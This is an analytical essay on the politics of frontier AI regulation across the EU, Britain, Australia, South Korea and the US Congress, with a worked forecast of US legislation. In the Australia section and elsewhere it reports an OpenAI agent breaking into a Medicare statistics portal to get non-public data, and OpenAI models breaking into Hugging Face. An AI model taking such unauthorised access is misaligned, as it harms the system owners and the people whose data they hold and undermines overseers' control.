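Companies and national governments had both complained about the pace, according to the law firm Cooley. National leaders had been asking for simpler rules since October 2024, after Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak competitiveness, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) officially attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Steptoe, six days before the first postponed duties would have begun.

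The high-risk duties would have fallen on banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, while the duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on a few American companies. Legislators therefore spared businesses that employ their voters. The late standards explain the delay almost as well, but they don't explain why the amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Legislators defended that change as removing an overlap with existing safety law, and it also pleased manufacturers. Fear of Washington explains the pattern poorly, because the EU kept the duties that American developers bear even though the Trump administration had repeatedly attacked European digital rules.

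There is little sign that voters noticed. The next European election is not until 2029, and the loudest complaints came from organised groups. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry thought the wider deregulation drive was too slow and digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of the total. Its headline paired the simplification with the ban on "nudifier" apps, which was the easiest part for members to claim credit for. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

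The duties on general-purpose models survived, but the Commission has limited capacity to enforce them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

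Enforcement has begun. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission doesn't face voters, so it can threaten this more freely than an elected minister could. If it recalled a popular model, though, national governments would hear the complaints and might press it to reverse the decision.

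### Britain's promised law

Responsibility for AI rules is unusually clear in Britain, where Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That month the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, said ministers would seek appropriate legislation. Ministers delayed it in early 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration, and by that summer were discussing a broader bill at least a year away.

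In September 2026, a spokesperson for new prime minister Andy Burnham's government said that existing rules might not always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) then listed ten gaps in British law. The government has no legal right to examine a model, developers need not report incidents, and no official can stop a release. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party.

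On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law. He said that testing before release should not be a legal duty and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026).

One electoral explanation is that the promise was never worth many votes. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds acknowledged the public wanted clear action, and British respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also put safety first. But if few people would change their vote over the issue, Labour loses little by breaking the promise. It could lose much more if a developer withheld a new model and told its British users that an AI law was the reason.

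This explains why Labour avoided a strict law but not why it passed no law at all. Newsom and Hochul kept most of the credit by signing disclosure laws that developers could tolerate, and Labour could have done the same with far more control over its legislature. The Online Safety Act shows that British governments will regulate American technology companies even when the companies object. Something other than votes seems to have deterred Labour from passing even a weak frontier law.

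Access to models is the best candidate. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only because developers let it. Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could lose this early access to American tools if Britain sets up a new regulator. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which showed how suddenly they can lose access. Ministers also had investment to protect, since American companies had pledged £31 billion alongside a technology agreement between the two governments in September 2025.

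The fear may still be exaggerated. The American restriction in June had nothing to do with British law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's remark that no country could pass such a law alone also conveniently shifts responsibility away from ministers, even if they believe it.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power fits Reynolds's position, because ministers could decide case by case whether to use it and risk a quarrel with Washington. Forecasters who track only bills with "frontier AI" in the title would miss clauses like this one.

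A future American law would help distinguish between the explanations for Britain's inaction. If Britain legislates soon after Congress does, access was probably the main obstacle. If it still doesn't legislate, ministers probably never thought a law would win enough votes to justify the effort.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's Labor government has a large majority in the House of Representatives but needs other parties' support to pass bills in the Senate. In its earlier National AI Plan, the government promised to monitor AI and respond to problems as they arose, according to Canberra Daily. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took a stronger line in his 15 July 2026 speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, promising legislation on mandatory standards by early 2027 (The New Daily, 2026).

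Albanese did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system four weeks earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government gave parliament. On 19 June the agent, which OpenAI was using internally without its usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

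OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

The Australian government disclosed the breach later that month. On 10 November it announced plans for a regulator that could heavily penalise developers for breaking safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider criminal law reform, and the review suggested making it an offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI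 model.

The promise to legislate came before the breach, but the breach probably made it stronger and more specific. The new reporting duty addresses exactly what went wrong, much as Congress responded to the elixir deaths of 1937 by strengthening the clause that would have prevented them. Measured against the drug checklist, the incident injured no patients, and Albanese called its direct implications minor, but the cause was clear and a single company was responsible. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee.

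Pushing for AI safeguards was certainly politically easier because the culprit was foreign. Few Australians work for OpenAI, and the company could hardly campaign against a reporting duty after waiting four weeks to report. Attacking it also distracted from the government's own failures. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, says the breach exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences, and a government with a clear majority would normally take the blame for those.

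Enforcing a law could carry much greater economic and diplomatic risks than announcing one. In August Albanese said Australia wanted investment in frontier AI and large data centres for training models, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* quotes him warning that legislating for every risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) notes that the breach also drew attention to Australia's technology relations with the United States.

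When an interviewer asked Albanese whether voters' anxiety was behind the new approach, he neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that Australia could either let AI take its course or shape it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*). By early December the government had promised a law for 2027 but had not passed one. Britain was in roughly the same position in July 2024, with a majority government and a public commitment, which is a reason not to treat the Australian law as nearly certain.

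### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act by 260 to 1 in December 2024, when the parties agreed on little else. President Yoon Suk Yeol had briefly declared martial law three weeks earlier. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government presented it as the world's first comprehensive AI law to apply in full. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain AI systems, and it requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and manage the risks.

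The South Korean government then said it would not impose fines for at least a year. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, 15,000 times as much. The Act also promotes the AI industry, so legislators could support it both as a safety law and as help for Korean companies.

This looks like claiming credit while delaying the costs, but the dates only partly fit. The grace period covered the local elections of June 2026, yet it could end in January 2027, more than a year before the Assembly election due in April 2028. Legislators who wanted to keep the costs away from their own election would have needed a longer delay. The ministry, not the Assembly, announced the grace period, and the ministry had a practical reason, since many small companies were unprepared.

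Industrial policy probably explains more. South Korea subsidises models from Naver, LG, SK Telecom and others so that they can compete with American and Chinese developers, and heavy fines would work against that aim. A better test of the government's intentions will be whether it ends the grace period as soon as it can or extends it.

### Comparing the five systems

| | Whom voters can blame | Who can block a law | Where the developers are | Position in early December 2026 |
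|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nobody clearly | Commission, Parliament or enough governments | Mostly abroad, with Mistral in France | Binding duties and a power to withdraw models |
| Britain | The governing party | Mainly the cabinet | Mostly abroad, though Google DeepMind is based in London | No frontier law |
| Australia | The governing party | Cabinet or Senate | Abroad | Law promised for 2027 |
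| South Korea | President and majority party | President or Assembly | At home, behind the leaders | Binding duties, fines suspended |
| United States | Several people, each able to blame the others | Committee chairs, leaders, 41 senators or the president | At home | No federal frontier law |

Clarity of responsibility doesn't predict who has acted. Responsibility is least clear in the EU, which has the strictest law, and clearest in Britain, which has none. Powell and Whitten studied how voters treat governments, not which laws governments pass, so this doesn't refute them. But a forecaster can't assume that an accountable government will regulate, because making it clearer whom to blame changes few votes where few voters care about the issue.

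The number of people who can block a law predicts adoption no better. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) argues that any change, including repeal, is harder when more people can block it. The EU's duties on AI models fit this, since repealing them would take a new proposal and two more votes. But the same institutions took less than eight months to postpone the high-risk duties once most of them wanted to.

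The location of developers fits these differences better than the political system does. The EU placed its strictest duties mainly on foreign companies, South Korea kept fines low for its own companies, and Congress has passed no binding rules for companies that employ Americans. Britain is the main exception at national level, and California is another because it regulated developers based there. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, and they acted at different times. The EU agreed its Act in December 2023, before Trump returned to office, and might have found it harder to pass in 2026.

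Electoral incentives are most useful for explaining which costs European legislators postponed and why Australia toughened its promise after the breach. Britain is better explained by fear of losing access to American models, and South Korea by industrial policy. But Australia also depends on American models and still promised a law, so dependence alone doesn't stop a government from promising one.

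For a country that relies on American models, a forecaster should therefore estimate the odds of a frontier rule separately with and without a binding American law. Suppose Britain has a 60 per cent chance of adopting a rule within three years if Congress adopts one early in that period, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. If Congress has a 25 per cent chance of doing so, Britain's overall chance is 30 per cent (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20). On these illustrative figures, news about whether Congress will act would change the British forecast more than most British polls would.

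## Forecasting the frontier AI bills before the US Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. None is likely to pass before they expire on 3 January 2027, so it is more useful to forecast what the incoming Democratic Congress will enact before its term ends on 3 January 2029.

### The three bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

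| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Chamber | House | Senate | House |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government |
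| Licence needed before release | No | Yes | No |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval required for each advanced model | No |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. This would have covered the unreleased OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. CAISI could also require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

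The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the hospital could seek damages from the developer. Liability and limits on the pace of research could cost developers more than any other part of the draft, so negotiators will probably trade them away first.

The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it was signed. If President Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, those provisions would take effect on 1 January 2029, two days before a new Congress and 19 days before a new president. Opponents could campaign against them in the 2028 elections, before any company had to comply.

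Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a larger package, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In his September piece *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July 2026 version, led by Jay Obernolte and Trahan. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), developers would have had to report serious incidents, and very large developers would also have had to submit to independent verification. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would have licensed the verifiers, not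 the models.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July version, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and no Republican has formally joined it, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. This fits the 2016 bargain over chemicals. But the revision also made other changes and came in a different political season, so the change to preemption may not be why Republicans haven't joined.

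Maloy is a counterexample, since she supports a bill without preemption. She said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Republicans from states that have written AI laws, or want to, may vote for a bill without preemption.

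Anthropic had also been showing lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked in October (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Hashim judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Congress could pass a similar bill because a large developer already accepts it. That makes a disclosure law more likely, but it may make a stricter law less likely if members feel they have dealt with the problem.

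### Whether the White House accord makes a law less likely

The executive branch's alternative is a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, overseen by the White House SI Force, a task force on superintelligence. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

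The parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology outlet. A company could therefore meet every deadline without monitoring whatever it found hardest to control.

Members of Congress can point to the accord when voters ask what Washington is doing, and Republicans can avoid choosing between their constituents and a president who dislikes regulation. Both reduce the pressure to pass a statute, at least while the deadlines are new and nobody has missed one.

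The accord could later increase that pressure, because developers that have already paid for audits would have reasons to want a statute, and so would the auditors. A missed deadline or an alarming audit would also give a bill's sponsors a specific complaint.

The administration's other system, an unpublished framework for frontier models, could have a similar effect. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto" licensing and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to the document. Some companies may prefer public rules to secret ones. A Democratic Congress can also hold hearings on the framework, where members may ask why such an important process has no basis in statute.

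The accord probably makes a law slightly less likely in early 2027 and any law that passes more likely to include audits. Meta's settlement with the states is a mildly encouraging precedent for the bills' supporters, because members of both parties treated it as a reason to go further.

### What changes in January 2027

As of the 6 November count, Democrats will hold 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. Even if every Democrat votes in favor, they will need six Republicans to end debate in the Senate, and 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

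House Democrats can therefore vote for a strict bill and expect the Senate or the president to stop it. This means a House vote in 2027 will be weak evidence that a law is coming, as the Senate's vote for KOSA was in 2024. A Senate vote on the same text would be much better evidence, since the bill would then need only Trump's signature.

Committee control also affects a bill's chances. If Democrats won the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published a framework on catastrophic AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers. Schiff's bill may have to give way to Cantwell's framework or be merged with it.

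House leaders sent the July FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The Science Committee had already approved a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each committee wants its own agency or bill, they could spend much of 2027 arguing, as senators argued in September 2026 over who should run the tests.

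Other AI issues will also compete with frontier safety bills for attention. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions from both parties in December over chips that may have reached China. Those hearings could make being tough on AI companies more popular, but they would also take up members' time and could channel their anger into export controls rather than safety rules.

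The 2028 election gives each party reasons both to act and to wait. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored a "kill switch" bill, argues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Republicans will be defending the White House, so they would probably take most of the blame for an AI disaster. A Republican presidential candidate might also want an AI record that doesn't depend on Trump's.

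Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails that voters want. The party ran against the AI industry in 2026, and after two years in control of Congress, Democrats will find it harder to blame Republicans alone if nothing has passed. But some Democrats may prefer to keep the issue for the campaign, or to hold out for a stricter law under a Democratic president. Weaver's work on polarised parties suggests that the temptation to wait grows as a party becomes more confident of winning.

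Both arguments assume that voters will notice what Congress does about frontier AI. The 2026 polls give little support for that, so the better electoral argument for acting is that it would protect members from blame after an incident. Members can also act on that argument more easily in 2027 than in 2028, when they will be campaigning and Democrats who expect to win will have a shorter wait until the election.

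### A worked forecast

This section forecasts whether a federal law will place a binding safety rule on frontier developers by 3 January 2029. Every percentage is an assumption unless it is attributed to someone.

Recent Congresses have enacted close to 2 per cent of the bills their members introduced, so this forecast starts by giving each frontier AI bill a 2 per cent chance of becoming law. The stalled AI bills that Saxena counted in 2026 are no reason to start higher.

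A 2 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The signs of intent to legislate then change those odds:

- Multiply by 4, because any of several frontier bills would count, and sponsors can merge them.
- Multiply by 3, because the sponsors will belong to the majority party in both chambers.
- Divide by 2, because the two chambers have no agreed text on preemption and liability.

The odds become 6 to 49, a probability of about 11 per cent. A starting rate of 1 per cent would give 6 per cent, and one of 4 per cent would give 20 per cent.

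The forecaster can check this by multiplying the chances that a bill gets through each stage, given that it has passed the one before. The table does this separately for each rung of the ladder, and each column covers laws at least that strict.

| Assumed chance | Disclosure | Testing or audits | Power to block | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve it | 80% | 70% | 60% | 25% |
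| Both chambers pass the same text | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Trump signs it or Congress overrides him | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| **Ordinary route** | **14%** | **7%** | **3%** | **0.3%** |
| Must-pass bill | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| After a new disaster | 10% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| **All routes together** | **30%** | **19%** | **10%** | **3%** |

For disclosure, multiplying the stages gives 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.50, or 14 per cent, reasonably close to 11 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same person chose both sets of numbers. The stages are more useful from here on, because news about a committee or a veto threat affects one of them at a time.

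The figures for committee approval are high because Democratic chairs can approve most bills they want. The figures for floor passage are much lower because a bill needs six Republican votes in the Senate and both chambers must agree on every clause. There is an even chance that Trump would sign a disclosure law, because he opposes new restrictions but signed an accord that leaves room for a later law. He is far less likely to sign a licensing law, since his June order ruled out a mandatory licence.

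Officials who can already hold up a model informally have little reason to want a licensing law that gives companies deadlines and a right to appeal. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That is some reason to rate a licence's chances higher, but the main supporters of formalising the system are likely to be Democrats and companies, and their support is not enough to get the president's signature.

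The next Congress should have two must-pass annual defence bills that could carry a frontier AI rule. Trump vetoed the defence bill passed in 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A frontier rule would therefore be more likely to survive a veto in a defence bill than by itself. Its supporters would still have to get it into the bill, though, and supporters of preemption will try to use the same bill.

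The forecast for the disaster route starts with an assumed 25 per cent chance of an incident that meets most of the checklist drawn from drug regulation and leaves Congress time to act. If one happens, the assumed chance that it produces at least a disclosure law that would not otherwise have passed is 40 per cent. The chance is 32 per cent for testing, 24 per cent for a power to block and 8 per cent for a licence. Multiplying each by 25 per cent gives the figures in the table.

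A disaster would most affect the chances of Congress creating a power to block models, because bills that would do so are already written. Moran's bill with Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Sponsors also add to existing bills after an incident. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the act after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. He also pushed for a committee vote in September. LegiScan still lists that version of the act as pending in committee.

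Adding the three routes' chances of success would count some outcomes twice, so the forecaster multiplies together their chances of failing. For a disclosure law, 0.86 × 0.90 × 0.90 gives about a 70 per cent chance that all three routes fail, and so about a 30 per cent chance that the law passes.

The 30 per cent estimate for a disclosure law treats the routes as independent, which probably makes it too high. Trump's opposition could block all of them at once, and a deal on preemption could open all of them. If the routes overlapped completely, the chance would be only 14 per cent, so a cautious forecaster might say 25 per cent.

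### How the answer changes

The next table starts from the 30 per cent estimate for disclosure and changes one assumption at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees approve it | 60% | 28% | 95% | 32% |
| Both chambers pass the same text | 15% | 24% | 60% | 38% |
| Signature or override | 20% | 24% | 80% | 37% |
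| Must-pass bill | 3% | 25% | 25% | 42% |
| A suitable disaster happens | 10% | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| A disaster produces a law | 20% | 26% | 70% | 36% |

Committee approval hardly affects the forecast, although it tends to make headlines. The must-pass route matters more than its starting value of 10 per cent suggests, because it avoids several obstacles at once. The forecast falls to 7 per cent with every assumption at its low value and rises to 73 per cent with every one at its high value, so a single figure without a range would overstate how much is known.

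These are chances of adoption, and some rules will be weakened afterwards. We assume that a disclosure law has a 70 per cent chance of keeping roughly its original strength until January 2031, and that a law requiring tests or audits has a 50 per cent chance, because it costs companies more and may start late. On those assumptions, the chance that a working rule exists by then is about 21 per cent for disclosure and 9 per cent for testing.

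### Signs to watch

A forecaster should decide in advance how much each piece of news would change the numbers, because it is easy to overreact to recent events. The totals here again refer to disclosure.

| Sign | When to look | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee sponsors the same text as a House bill | First half of 2027 | Raise "same text" to 60%, for a total of 38% |
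| Both chambers' defence bills contain a frontier safety clause | Summer and autumn of 2027 and 2028 | Raise "must-pass bill" to 25%, for a total of 42% |
| Trump asks Congress to write the accord into law | Any time | Raise "signature" to 80%, for a total of 37% |
| Trump threatens to veto even a disclosure bill | Before a floor vote | Lower "signature" to 20%, for a total of 24% |
| Sponsors in the two chambers still describe the preemption clause in opposite ways | End of 2027 | Lower "same text" to 15%, for a total of 24% |
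| The House passes a strict bill with almost no Republican votes | Any time | Change very little |

If two signs appear together, the forecaster should change both assumptions and recalculate. For example, if a senior Republican sponsors a shared text and Trump also asks for a law, the probability of passage by the ordinary route rises to 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 38 per cent, and the total probability rises to 50 per cent.

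Some developments would change the odds of only one kind of rule. If Obernolte formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, testing would become more likely, particularly if he accepted independent verification without preemption. If the companies' auditors are in place by January and the White House publishes their findings, members may be more willing to accept a statutory audit. Dropping liability from the SAFE AI Act would weaken the bill but make a power to block slightly more likely to pass.

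Missed deadlines under the accord are harder to interpret. If a company fails to hire an auditor by 31 December and members of both parties demand a law, the odds should rise. If the White House extends the deadline and few members object, the accord is probably reducing the pressure on Congress, and the odds should fall a little.

### Common errors

Support in a poll doesn't always turn into votes. Hashim and colleagues link to a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The result may well be accurate, but before changing the forecast, a forecaster should estimate how many of those voters care about the issue, would notice what a politician does about it, and would switch their vote because of it.

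Sponsorship is also easy to mistake for intent to pass a bill. In mid-September 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described bills or proposals from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. A day later, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Congress left for the election without acting. A new sponsor should change the forecast only if that person controls a committee or the floor schedule, or brings votes the bill did not have.

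A single election can also be mistaken for a trend. Democrats won 257 House seats in 2008, almost as many as in 2026, then lost a net 63 at the next election. Between those elections, the House passed a major climate bill, but the Senate never voted on it, even though Democrats held as many as 60 seats there and the president wanted to sign it.
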